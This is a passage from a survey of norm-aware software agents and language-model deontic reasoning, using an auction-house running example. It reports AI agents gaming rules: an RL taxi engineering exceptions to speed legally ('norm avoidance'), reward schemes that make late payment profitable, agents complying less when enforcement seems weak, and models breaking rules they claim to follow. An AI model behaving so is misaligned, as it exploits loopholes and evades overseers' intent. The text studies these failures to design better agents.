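Finding a norm that classifies every run correctly is computationally hard (NP-complete). Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues therefore generate candidate revisions and choose among them by how well they fit the data. In their simulation, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals. A designer may also want to change a norm as little as possible because its users already accept it. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding the smallest sufficient change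 is also NP-complete.

The method treats the labels as correct, so a careless definition of a bad result produces a bad norm. The logs also show how agents behaved under the old norm, and that behaviour may change under the new one. Once the deadline is four o'clock, buyers who used to pay at one may wait until five to four, and a slow transfer will then delay the seller's money. The house would have to collect new data and check again. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of methods for detecting, creating and adapting norms, and found gaps in scalability and real-world applicability.

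Revisions can also cause new failures. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake scenario, the operator postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can update the maps more often, and several drones stop working a few days later. The operator's supervisor then adds a norm that requires consulting a technician before reducing maintenance. After another drone runs out of power in the cold, every drone must do a more elaborate battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren warn that inquiries in human organisations tend to add layers of bureaucracy in this way. They would prefer to impose new rules only on the agents that have shown they need them, but they consider how to do this an open problem.

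## How norm-aware agents decide whether to comply

A fine can deter a buyer only if the buyer's program takes it into account. Norm-aware agents represent norms explicitly and can choose whether to comply, but how they choose depends on their design. A buyer with a debt and an empty account may pay under one design and default under another.

### Where a norm can enter

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle:

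1. It observes its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It works out which goals to pursue.
3. For each goal, it searches its library for suitable plans and keeps those whose conditions match its beliefs.
4. It commits to one of these plans, which becomes an intention.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention and starts again.

A norm can enter at the second step as a goal. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, proposed keeping obligations, norms and desires separate from goals, so that a goal can arise from any of them. At the third step, a norm can filter out plans, and at the fourth it can count against a plan.

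Filtering plans out of an agent's library suits prohibitions better than obligations, because it does not make the agent do what it is obliged to do. Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's extension of the BDI language AgentSpeak therefore adds a goal for each obligation and suppresses the plans that would break a prohibition. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that these agents cannot deliberately violate a norm.

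### BOID: character as an order

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent for situations where it cannot satisfy all the demands on it. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these four components contains rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent collects conclusions in a set E, which starts with its observations W:

E₀ = W

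Eᵢ₊₁ = everything that follows from Eᵢ together with w

Here w is the conclusion of the highest-ranking rule that applies. A rule applies if its condition a is in E and the negation of its conclusion is not, so an early conclusion blocks any later one that contradicts it. Whenever the agent applies an obligation, intention or desire, it returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences.

An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that puts desires before beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. If it wants a holiday, it concludes that it will have one, even though it cannot get time off work. They call an agent "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if the reverse is true. An agent whose earlier intentions override both is "simple-minded",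 or stable.

In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a good hotel and is obliged not to spend too much. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The social version of the agent chooses a cheap hotel, while the selfish version chooses a good one.

The order of components does not resolve a conflict between two obligations. BOID can instead build a complete set of conclusions for each choice and then select one of the sets. Waiting until the sets are complete allows the agent to consider side effects, which may matter more than the duties themselves. For instance, Al is obliged to do incompatible tasks for Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he won't do his task. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to tell him could damage Al's reputation for reliability. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select a set, including at random, and concede that all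 of them have drawbacks.

### NoA: plans with labels

In *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003), obligations motivate an agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. When an obligation comes into force, the agent looks for plans that would fulfil it and checks them against its other norms. If a plan would break one of them, the agent labels the plan with that norm but keeps it available.

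Suppose the buyer must pay 50 euros by noon and its account is empty. It could overdraw the account, which the buyer's owner forbids, or resell a lot it already owns. Only overdrawing is labeled as a violation, so the buyer resells the lot. If nobody wants the lot, every remaining option breaks a norm, since overdrawing violates the owner's ban and not paying violates rule 1.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) says that NoA agents respect norms as far as they can and break them only when they cannot comply. The architecture does not model punishments, so the size of the surcharge does not affect the agent's decision. The labels can also be useful outside the agent. *Norm Refinement*, by Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, uses the conflicts that NoA finds to inform contract renegotiation. For example, the buyer could show the house that it has no lawful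 way to pay by noon and ask for another hour.

### N-2APL: duties on a schedule

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, let the sanction influence the decision. In their language, N-2APL, the buyer receives its duty as an event with four parts:

obligation(buyer, lot 7 paid, noon, surcharge)

The buyer adds "lot 7 paid" to its goals, with noon as the deadline. The priority of this goal depends on how important it is to the buyer to avoid the surcharge. The buyer then schedules its plans, each of which comes with an estimate of how long it takes. A plan π fits the schedule only if

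ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π)

where ne is the time at which the plan will next run, et its total running time, ex the time it has already run and dl its deadline. Some plans need the agent's undivided attention, and only one of these can run at a time. If the plans do not all fit, the agent keeps those with the highest priority. It treats a prohibition in a similar way, by comparing the sanction for breaking it with the importance of the goal.

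Now suppose it is eleven o'clock and the buyer's account will stay empty until one. The buyer can raise the 50 euros by reselling a lot, which takes 40 minutes. The buyer's owner also wants it to bid for lot 9 in a sale that closes at noon. Bidding takes another 40 minutes, and the buyer can't do both tasks at once.

A social BOID buyer observes that it has won lot 7. Its first obligation rule adds "pay by noon". A belief rule then adds "do not bid for lot 9", because the buyer does not have time to do both. This blocks its desire to bid for lot 9, so it pays.

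A selfish BOID buyer first adds "bid for lot 9" and then infers "do not pay by noon" from its beliefs. Not paying by noon blocks the obligation to pay but meets the condition of rule 4, so the buyer also concludes that it owes the surcharge.

An N-2APL buyer finds that the two plans would take until 12:20 and that it has to drop one. If its owner cares more about lot 9 than about a surcharge of 5 euros, it bids and pays late. If the house bans late payers instead of charging them, and the owner cares more about avoiding a ban than about lot 9, the same buyer pays on time:

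| Buyer | Sanction is 5 euros | Sanction is a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social BOID | pays on time | pays on time |
| Selfish BOID | bids for lot 9 | bids for lot 9 |
| N-2APL | bids for lot 9 | pays on time |

A programmer can make an N-2APL agent social or selfish by ranking all its obligations above or below all its other goals. N-2APL can also rank a particular goal against a particular sanction, whereas the BOID types rank whole classes of motives.

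N-2APL achieves this by making the strong assumption that one higher-priority item outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. If lot 9 matters more than one surcharge, it also matters more than fifty. Alechina and colleagues show that without this assumption the agent's deliberation about norms becomes intractable. They also assume that the agent knows in advance exactly how long each plan will take.

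Winikoff and colleagues criticise N-2APL and several similar designs because their agents cannot add steps to a plan in order to comply. In their example, an agent takes the train to work and must have a ticket. Winikoff and colleagues turn the norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. The designer links this goal to the train plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each option has notes on its consequences, such as "medium speed" or "reputation loss", and the agent chooses according to its preferences among them.

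The method works with existing BDI languages but has difficulty with prohibitions on states, because BDI platforms do not look ahead. An agent may not detect that a plan will leave it on a train without a ticket. The suggested workaround is to prohibit the action of boarding without a ticket.

### Adding up penalties

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give each norm penalty points, usually from 1 to 3, and add up the points for a whole plan. Three minor violations can therefore count as much as one serious one, which N-2APL's ranking does not allow. Their program uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a list of logical rules. At each step of a possible plan, the program determines which norms apply, which of them the agent breaks and how many penalty points to add.

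The agent has two modes. In an emergency, it takes the fastest plan and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast ones. Otherwise, it first minimises penalties and then time. Tummala and Inclezan illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that has to cross a small grid of streets:

| Mode | Time units | Penalty points | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 30 | 15 | enters a "Do not enter" road and speeds on every street |
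| Non-emergency | 67 | 0 | takes a longer route and stops for a school bus |

Violations that could hurt people get 50 points, and a separate constraint rules out any plan that contains one, even in an emergency. For dilemmas in which every plan harms someone, a designer can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise such violations.

Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with an earlier one whose "risky" agents ignored the rules and chose the plan with the fewest steps. In 14 scenarios set in a building with locked doors and fires, the new program found each plan in under half a second, while the old one took two to four seconds. In 13 traffic scenarios, the new program took roughly 4 to 19 seconds and the old one less than 2, mainly because the new program also had to optimise driving speeds. A revised version took less than 6 seconds.

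The new plans were better in several ways. In one emergency scenario, the old agent drove on while pedestrians were crossing, and the new one stopped for them. The old agent also sometimes chose to drive at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because it counted the steps in a plan but ignored how long they took.

However, the new agent approached those pedestrians at 85 mph on a street with a limit of 25. The program treats all speeds above 55 mph as equally fast and gives the same 3-point penalty for any excess of 20 mph or more, so it ranks 65 mph and 85 mph equally. The ban on harming people did not prevent this because it covers only rules that someone has marked as protecting people, and the speed limit was not marked. Tummala and Inclezan chose the points for illustration and want experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set real ones.

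### When the agent learns from rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. It has no library of plans to filter or label, but a designer can still influence it through the reward or by limiting the actions it may choose.

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues took the first route in 2019 with the "restraining bolt". The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, such as "if noon passes without payment, the buyer eventually pays the surcharge". Software converts the rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records past events relevant to the rule. The agent observes this state along with its surroundings and receives extra reward when its behaviour satisfies the rule. Without the automaton, a buyer that saw only its current balance could not learn to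 act differently after missing a deadline than after meeting it.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to express as rewards. If a buyer gets 10 points for paying on time and 10 points for paying the surcharge after paying late, the rewards give it no reason to pay on time.

A better scheme gives 10 points for each rule that the buyer satisfies. A punctual buyer automatically satisfies the rule about late payment, so it gets 20 points, against 10 for a late buyer that pays the surcharge and none for one that does not. This is the right order. But suppose the buyer also earns 15 points by using the money elsewhere until the afternoon, and the surcharge costs it 2:

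| Outcome | Points for rules | Other gains and costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Pays late with the surcharge | 10 | 15 − 2 | 23 |
| Pays late without the surcharge | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The buyer learns to pay late every time and add the surcharge. Doubling the points for each rule makes paying on time the best choice again, with 40 points against 33 for paying late. But if the buyer can earn 30 points from a delay, paying late scores 48. The house's rules only rank the outcomes, but a reward must also specify how much better one outcome is than another. To choose safe numbers, the designer needs to know the most an agent could gain from a violation.

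Alcaraz makes the same objection to treating violations as deductions from the reward. If the reward has no upper limit, no fixed deduction can guarantee compliance. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because this would raise a negative reward to zero and make two violations no worse than one.

Another problem is that learning agents usually discount later rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Alcaraz therefore advises against discounting violations in tasks that have an end.

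A normative supervisor limits the agent's actions. In a design by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor receives the agent's observations before each action and uses defeasible logic to work out which actions are legal. The agent then chooses the legal action with the highest expected reward. The designer can change the norms without changing the reward.

Alcaraz identifies two weaknesses in this design. The supervisor may allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. If no action is legal, the agent must choose an illegal one without having learned how many further violations each would cause. Neufeld later addressed these problems by having the agent learn to predict violations separately from rewards.

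### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz builds on Neufeld's later agent in a system called π-NoCCHIO. The learning agent plays the part of Pinocchio, who would do anything for a reward, and a "judge" acts as Jiminy Cricket. The judge contains a model of each party with an interest in the agent's behaviour, such as a taxi company and the police. After each action, it decides as follows whether the agent has broken a norm:

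1. It translates the situation into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road".
2. Counts-as rules turn these facts into arguments for and against applying the norm.
3. The judge combines the arguments from all parties and works out which ones survive the others' attacks.
4. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

For example, stopping on the road is prohibited. A taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, but the police reply that there is a car park nearby. This reply defeats the exception, so the norm applies to taxis again.

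The agent keeps two estimates for every action, one of the future reward and one of the future violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi wants to collect a customer near a car park in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
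|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road were worth a million points. The same method should rank the outcomes of a contrary-to-duty obligation correctly, however much money is at stake. A punctual buyer has no violations, a late buyer that pays the surcharge has one, and a late buyer that does not pay it has two. Alcaraz's taxi tests do not cover this case because they contain only prohibitions and their exceptions.

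Alcaraz trained the agent on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms, which prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. In the basic version, the agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. In a second version, it scored the maximum of 140.5. It also learned to obey the speed limit when a simulated human switched off an exception to it. A variant that could tolerate one violation took a shortcut across the pavement for a higher reward.

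The norms allowed a taxi to speed if it had a passenger in the evening and was therefore late. In the second version, the agent earned the maximum score by waiting for evening so that it could drive fast, instead of hurrying to the passenger. Alcaraz calls this unwelcome behavior norm avoidance, meaning that an agent brings about an exception to a norm in order to escape it. Another example is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds to make up the time.

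To discourage this, Alcaraz has the agent also learn how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely, and it avoids using exceptions it is responsible for. Alcaraz tested three versions of this method on six small problems. The versions behaved correctly in four, five and six of the problems, compared with one for an agent that maximized only reward.

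The most successful version also allows for innocent motives. A tram may wait at a busy stop if serving more passengers is one of its goals, but it should then shorten its next stop instead of speeding. The designer must tell the agent which states count as goals, and Alcaraz decided which behaviour was correct. Each of the six problems has only a few states and involves no randomness, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work on a real tram line.

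### Should agents be able to break norms?

Conflicts between norms are a practical objection to the view, considered by Broersen and colleagues, that programs should never break rules, just as they should never fail. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* points out that an agent's planning fails if it may not violate any norm and cannot resolve a conflict between them. An agent that stops working can also do harm, for instance during a rescue.

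Others see violations as useful in themselves. Winikoff and colleagues value norms for their flexibility, and mention people who broke a COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions respond differently to different kinds of disobedience. Institutions would punish some violations but also record them as a sign that a norm may need reform. They would punish trolls too, but would not count trolls' violations towards reform.

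Alcaraz takes a stricter view, arguing that artificial agents should behave ideally as well as permissibly. On this view, people may exploit a loophole, such as adopting a dog to be allowed out during a lockdown, because they have a right to own a dog, but artificial agents have no rights. Even π-NoCCHIO, though, breaks a norm when every available action would break one, so the dispute is about whether an agent may also violate a norm it could have obeyed.

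The strongest argument for letting agents violate norms is the case of a buyer that discovers, an hour before payment is due at noon, that its lot is a forgery. A buyer programmed in N-2APL can withhold payment if keeping its money matters more to it than avoiding the sanction. But the same calculation lets it withhold payment for a genuine lot whenever that is profitable, because the calculation doesn't represent the norm's purpose. Winikoff and colleagues also include the chance of getting caught in their estimate of a fine, so their agents may break more norms when monitoring is poor.

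Tummala and Inclezan's compromise seems the most reasonable of these approaches. It absolutely forbids violations that could hurt people and penalizes the rest. But someone has to list the dangerous violations in advance, and the car that drove at 85 mph towards a pedestrian crossing shows how easily a list can miss one.

An auction house in an open system cannot choose how its buyers make decisions. It can raise the surcharge, which may persuade an N-2APL buyer to pay on time. The selfish BOID buyer would still pay late, so the house needs to take a deposit from that buyer or lock the storeroom.

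## How well language models reason about obligations and permissions

A programmer gives a BDI buyer its norms in a form the program can process, but a buyer built on a language model reads the auction's rules in ordinary English and has to work out what they require. This takes several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. It should infer from "the winner must pay by noon" that the winner may pay by noon, find the clauses that apply to its own purchase in twenty pages of conditions of sale, and notice when another agent has broken a rule. If the auctioneer asks for "the vase" when there are three on the table, it should use what it knows about auctions to pick the right one.

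### Drawing valid inferences

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. In 640 problems the sentences were about obligations and permissions. Another 480 used epistemic modals, words such as "certain" and "might" that express what someone knows. A further set of syllogisms had two premises each. GPT-4o had the highest score on the normative problems. These are its percentages of correct answers, published in October 2025:

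| Problems | Question only | With solved examples | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise, normative | 84.2 | 97.0 | 85.3 |
| One premise, epistemic | 93.8 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Syllogisms, normative | 78.3 | 92.3 | 85.9 |
| Syllogisms, epistemic | 62.9 | 84.0 | 76.9 |

Psychologists generally find that people reason better about norms than about other subjects. GPT-4o also reasoned better about norms in the syllogisms, but in the one-premise problems it did so only when given solved examples.

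GPT-4o's oddest errors concerned the step from "must" to "may", which is axiom D of standard deontic logic. Without examples, it accepted this step in 57% of cases, but it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The test's wording explains some of these errors. The test sometimes expresses permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o refused, as most English speakers would, to conclude that people who must look after their health can choose to do so.

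Other errors are harder to excuse. GPT-4o inferred "you must not" from "you are not permitted to" in 72% of cases, and in only 32% when told to reason step by step. It scored 94% on problems that agreed with common sense but 72% on those that contradicted it, so an auction house with unusual rules should expect more mistakes. The solved examples helped a great deal, but they included one of every pattern, even Ross's paradox about mailing or burning a letter, so a model could get these problems right by copying.

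Some of the benchmark's "correct" answers would also be wrong in an auction. If all winners must pay by noon on Monday and this buyer does not have to, the benchmark's answer is that the buyer is not a winner. If the rules are defeasible, the buyer might be a winner with a bank-holiday extension.

Wason's selection task, a classic of cognitive psychology, tests whether someone knows which facts could reveal a violation of a rule. For example, the rule might be that a buyer who wins must pay, and the four cards might read "won", "did not win", "paid" and "did not pay". Each card describes one buyer, with whether they won on one side and whether they paid on the other. To check the rule, the solver should turn over "won" and "did not pay", because only a winner who did not pay breaks it. Fewer than 10% of people solve the abstract version with letters and numbers, but people do much better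 when the rule is a norm.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 problems with norms, such as a nurse's duty to wear gloves if there is blood, and 80 with arbitrary descriptive rules. Every model did better on the norms, by 5 to 41 percentage points. Without examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved all the normative problems and 70% of the others, while the small Gemma 3 4B solved only 17.5% of the normative ones. The norms also made sense and the descriptive rules did not, so the word "must" may not be the cause of the difference.

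When the models erred on norms, they tended to choose cards that repeated the rule's words, which makes omissions easier to miss than forbidden acts. If a buyer in debt must not bid, the incriminating card reads "bid", as in the rule, but if a winner must pay, it reads "did not pay". The smaller gpt-oss-20b picked the incriminating card 95% of the time for prohibitions of this form, but 55% of the time for the corresponding obligations.

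Models can also mistake ordinary sentences for obligations. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether everyday sentences were "deontic". In June 2025, GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic, and 98% after the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". These words influenced people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average human rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3 and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

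The size of this effect depends on the question asked, since a sentence containing "must" is arguably deontic whatever its subject. When Park and colleagues asked whether each sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none, with or without the added words. The added words still misled several other models. In 110 stories about people who could not fulfil an obligation, the added words made little difference. Four solved examples and a request for reasons cut the average rate of false obligations across six models from 88% to 28%.

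A similar error occurs with permissions in real policies. The system in *PolicyKG* (August 2026) classified institutional rules with 86.9% accuracy, but it labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. An auction house that made this mistake with the rule "a buyer may collect on the day of the sale" would penalise buyers who collected the next day.

When language models write, they use words like "must" and "should" less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that people giving advice used such words about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times. An agent that passes on an institution's rules might therefore make them sound optional, although the paper did not test this.

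### Applying long rules to a case

In practice, an agent usually has to find the relevant rule among many others before it can infer anything. The largest test of this is *DEONTICBENCH*, by Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), which appeared in April 2026. It contains 6,232 tasks in four areas of US law and policy:

- **Federal tax:** 100 tasks ask for the tax someone owes, and 276 ask whether a claim about a taxpayer is correct.
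- **Airline baggage:** 300 tasks ask for the total fee.
- **Immigration:** 242 tasks ask whether an appeal succeeded.
- **State housing law:** 5,314 tasks are yes-or-no questions.

Each task supplies the rules and the facts. For tax, the statute is about 6,100 tokens long and the case description about 80. Few of the tasks need deontic operators, because the model mostly has to work out how much someone owes or whether a condition holds.

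Dou and colleagues had each model answer directly, write a program in the logic language Prolog that computed the answer, and write such a program after seeing examples. They report results for "hard" subsets with 251 tasks in all. To find candidates, they had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task, and kept the tasks where at least one program failed. People then removed the ambiguous cases, and some of the remaining tasks went back into the training data. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would err on ordinary cases.

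This table gives the scores of three of the strongest models in the order direct answer / program / program after examples. Scores in the first two rows are the percentage of correct amounts. The other rows use macro-F1, which averages performance on "yes" and "no" cases and has a maximum of 100.

| Hard tasks | GPT-5.1 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (35) | 15.9 / 44.0 / 33.1 | 33.5 / 44.4 / 15.2 | 41.2 / 21.9 / 21.6 |
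| Baggage fees (80) | 28.4 / 40.2 / 52.3 | 37.8 / 18.5 / 90.8 | 6.2 / 5.7 / 85.8 |
| Tax claims (30) | 54.0 / 20.2 / 28.7 | 59.5 / 32.3 / 29.5 | 70.0 / 43.9 / 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 71.5 / 65.9 / 61.4 | 52.6 / 48.5 / 49.4 | 7.2 / 63.0 / 63.1 |
| Housing questions (78) | 18.4 / 41.2 / 46.8 | 20.8 / 39.6 / 43.0 | 32.1 / 45.0 / 42.9 |

No method was best on every task. Examples helped a lot with baggage fees, where every case uses the same airline policy, while direct answers were best for tax claims. The comparison is somewhat biased against Prolog because the hard tasks are ones where programs had failed, but Dou and colleagues had already discarded any task for which they could not generate a working program in two attempts.

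Many of the differences could also be due to chance. On tax owed, the 95% interval is about 29 to 60 for o3's best score and about 26 to 57 for Claude's direct answers. Claude's 7.2 on immigration appeals is far below the 50 or so expected from random guessing. This may reflect unreadable output more than bad legal reasoning, since answers that the software could not parse counted as wrong.

Models that answered directly nearly always gave an answer, but more of their answers were wrong than those of models that wrote Prolog. The latter more often produced nothing usable, such as a program that would not run. An auction house may prefer a crash to a wrong answer, because it can then refer the case to a person. However, many of the faulty programs did run, and their wrong answers looked no different from right ones.

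Dou and colleagues examined the tasks on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed with every program. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from using the wrong rule. In baggage cases, most errors were numerical, such as a mistake about a threshold. For tax owed, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. More training raised the baggage score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 to as much as 60, but its score on tax owed never reached 10.

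Models can also look up rules as they need them. In *DAR*, by Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), models searched the statute with software tools instead of receiving it in the prompt. In June 2026, this raised GPT-5.2's score on the hard tasks about tax owed from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34% to 11%, while that of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77%, the highest of any model. Some of the failures were due to slowness, as open-weight models exceeded the ten-minute limit in a quarter of their trials with this set of tools. These figures are not comparable with those from April. When answering directly, GPT-5.1 scored 54% here, against 16% in the earlier test.

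Newer models still make mistakes with tax. *Law And Order* (October 2026) tested models on complete US tax returns for 2025. GPT-6 scored from 38% to 88% on the paper's four measures without translating the rules into logic. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored within four percentage points of GPT-6 on each measure.

A formal version of a law can give the expected answer without being faithful to the text. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026) audited one of DeonticBench's own reference programs. The program correctly confirms that a married couple with a taxable income of $42,876 owes $7,208. But three of its tax brackets have an upper limit and no lower one, so the couple also falls into higher brackets and the program can derive other amounts for them. The benchmark accepted the program because its answer matched the label. Training a model on such programs risks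 teaching it the mistake.

### Noticing violations

A monitor has to recognise a violation in a stream of events, often without being told which event is relevant. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this. The researchers generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Peter entered the study" or "Phone rang". Three models judged whether anyone in each story had broken any of ten household norms, and the researchers compared their judgements with the majority view of three people.

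In March 2024, ChatGPT-4 agreed with the people in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. The 86% overstates how well ChatGPT-4 detected violations, because most norms in most stories were not broken. It missed 51% of the violations that people saw, but raised a false alarm in only 4% of the other cases. It was more accurate on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (83%), which fits the later finding that models overlook omissions.

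Some of the misses may have been reasonable caution. ChatGPT-4 often replied that it could not determine whether there was a violation, and He and colleagues counted this as "no violation" because the people had never chosen that option. One norm required the person closest to the phone to answer it, but the stories came without a floor plan, so "undefined" would be an appropriate result for a monitor to return.

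Scores were much higher two years later, on an easier test. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (March 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips of the same events. The stories covered five familiar norms, such as not littering and knocking before entering a room. Eight questions per story asked what the norm was, whether anyone had broken it, and how others had reacted. On average, the models answered 95% of the questions correctly for text and 84% for images. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%.

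Language models had the most difficulty with stories about metanorms, in which a bystander scolds the offender and then the people who did nothing about the offence. Median accuracy fell to 75%, compared with 96% for ordinary violations. An auction house with supervisors faces the same problem, since it needs to detect when a manager has failed to act against an accountant.

Two of the paper's authors decided the correct answers, although outside evaluators who checked two of the five norms almost always agreed with them. A more serious limit is that littering and queues appear often in every model's training data, so the results do not show how well these models would detect violations of a new rule specific to one auction house.

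### Letting a norm settle what someone means

People rely on norms to understand requests. "Hand me the mug" means a clean mug if the speaker is serving coffee and a dirty one if the speaker is washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also use norms this way. They wrote 120 scenes in which a person asks a robot for an object and several objects fit the request. They kept the 51 scenes where the object favoured by the norm received the most votes or tied for the most in a study with 210 participants, and generated 9,000 variations from them.

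In February 2026, GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57% of the time from the description alone. Adding a precise version of the scene in logic raised this to only 60%, but also adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. Across all twelve models, the average was 44% with or without the logic and 71% with the norms. The smallest Llama model reached only 27% even with the norms.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have too little knowledge of unstated norms but can follow norms that are made explicit. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Even in the scenes the researchers kept, only 31% to 65% of participants, depending on the norm, chose the expected object and nothing else. Statistical agreement between participants was close to zero for most of the norms. A model's choice of a different object may therefore have been as reasonable as the same choice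 by a participant. If so, giving models the list of norms would have helped mainly by indicating which interpretation the researchers wanted.

Most of these models did well when given a rule that settled what a phrase meant, which would still be useful in an auction. An auction house that can publish such a rule for "the vase" does not need buyers to share its intuitions about what the phrase means.

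### Knowing a norm and following it

Most of these tests present the relevant norm with a question about it, which alerts the model that a norm is at issue. A buyer in a live auction gets no such prompt. While bidding for lot 9, it has to remember that payment for lot 7 is due, have the facts it needs, prefer paying to other uses of the money, and send the payment. A correct answer about rule 1 shows only that the buyer could work out its duty if asked.

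A model can break a rule because it lacks the facts needed to apply it, and better deontic reasoning doesn't help in such cases. For example, an agent can't obey a ban on selling to its owner's other agents if nobody tells it which agents those are. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (April 2026) tested models while hiding information on which a policy depended. GPT-5.4 broke the policy in 58 of 60 risky cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 54, but it also made the most errors in the safe cases, 8 out of 60.

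A model's description of its own rules is also a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (April 2026), four models said they would never give advice on poisoning animals, but they scored between 0.21 and 0.72 for consistency with that rule, where 1 is perfect consistency. The mismatch was widest for religious content, where the average score was 0.012. Models said they would refuse to promote a religion, then wrote nearly every promotional post the researchers requested.

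Giving an agent the rule does not always help either. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a June experiment in which three models played poker with or without an explicit decision rule in the prompt. Including the rule did not reliably make any of the models follow it more closely. The mug result was very different, probably because "serve with clean items" takes no calculation and a poker strategy does. Claude Haiku often misapplied the poker rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely did, but it applied the rule to poor estimates of its chances of winning. In the auction, the payment deadline is more like the mug rule, while a bidding limit that depends on the expected resale price is more like the poker rule.

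Finally, an agent may understand a rule but decide that breaking it is worthwhile. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026) found two extremes among current models. Some treat a regulation as binding almost regardless of its wording, the user's wishes or the chance of punishment. Others weigh it against costs and deadlines, and comply less when the wording is softer or enforcement is less prominent. These correspond roughly to the social BOID buyer, which always puts its obligations before its desires, and the N-2APL buyer, which compares the sanction with its other goals. Anyone can tell which type those programs are by reading their code, but neither a language model's benchmark scores nor its developer's account of its training predicted its type.

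In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in tasks that did not involve norms. Agents moved through simple grid worlds while the researchers estimated the agents' beliefs from their reports and internal states. The agents often had the right information and still chose the wrong move. Better knowledge of the rules would not correct failures of this kind.

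Wrong answers do not reliably predict conduct either. A buyer that denies that "must pay" implies "may pay" can still pay at eleven every time, and one that misunderstands rule 3 still cannot collect an unpaid lot if the storeroom is locked. An auction house that wants to know how a buyer will behave should therefore test it in trial auctions with play money. The trials should vary the wording of the rules, the size of the surcharge and the apparent chance of getting caught, because a buyer that pays on time under some conditions may not under others.

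## Translating written rules into formal norms

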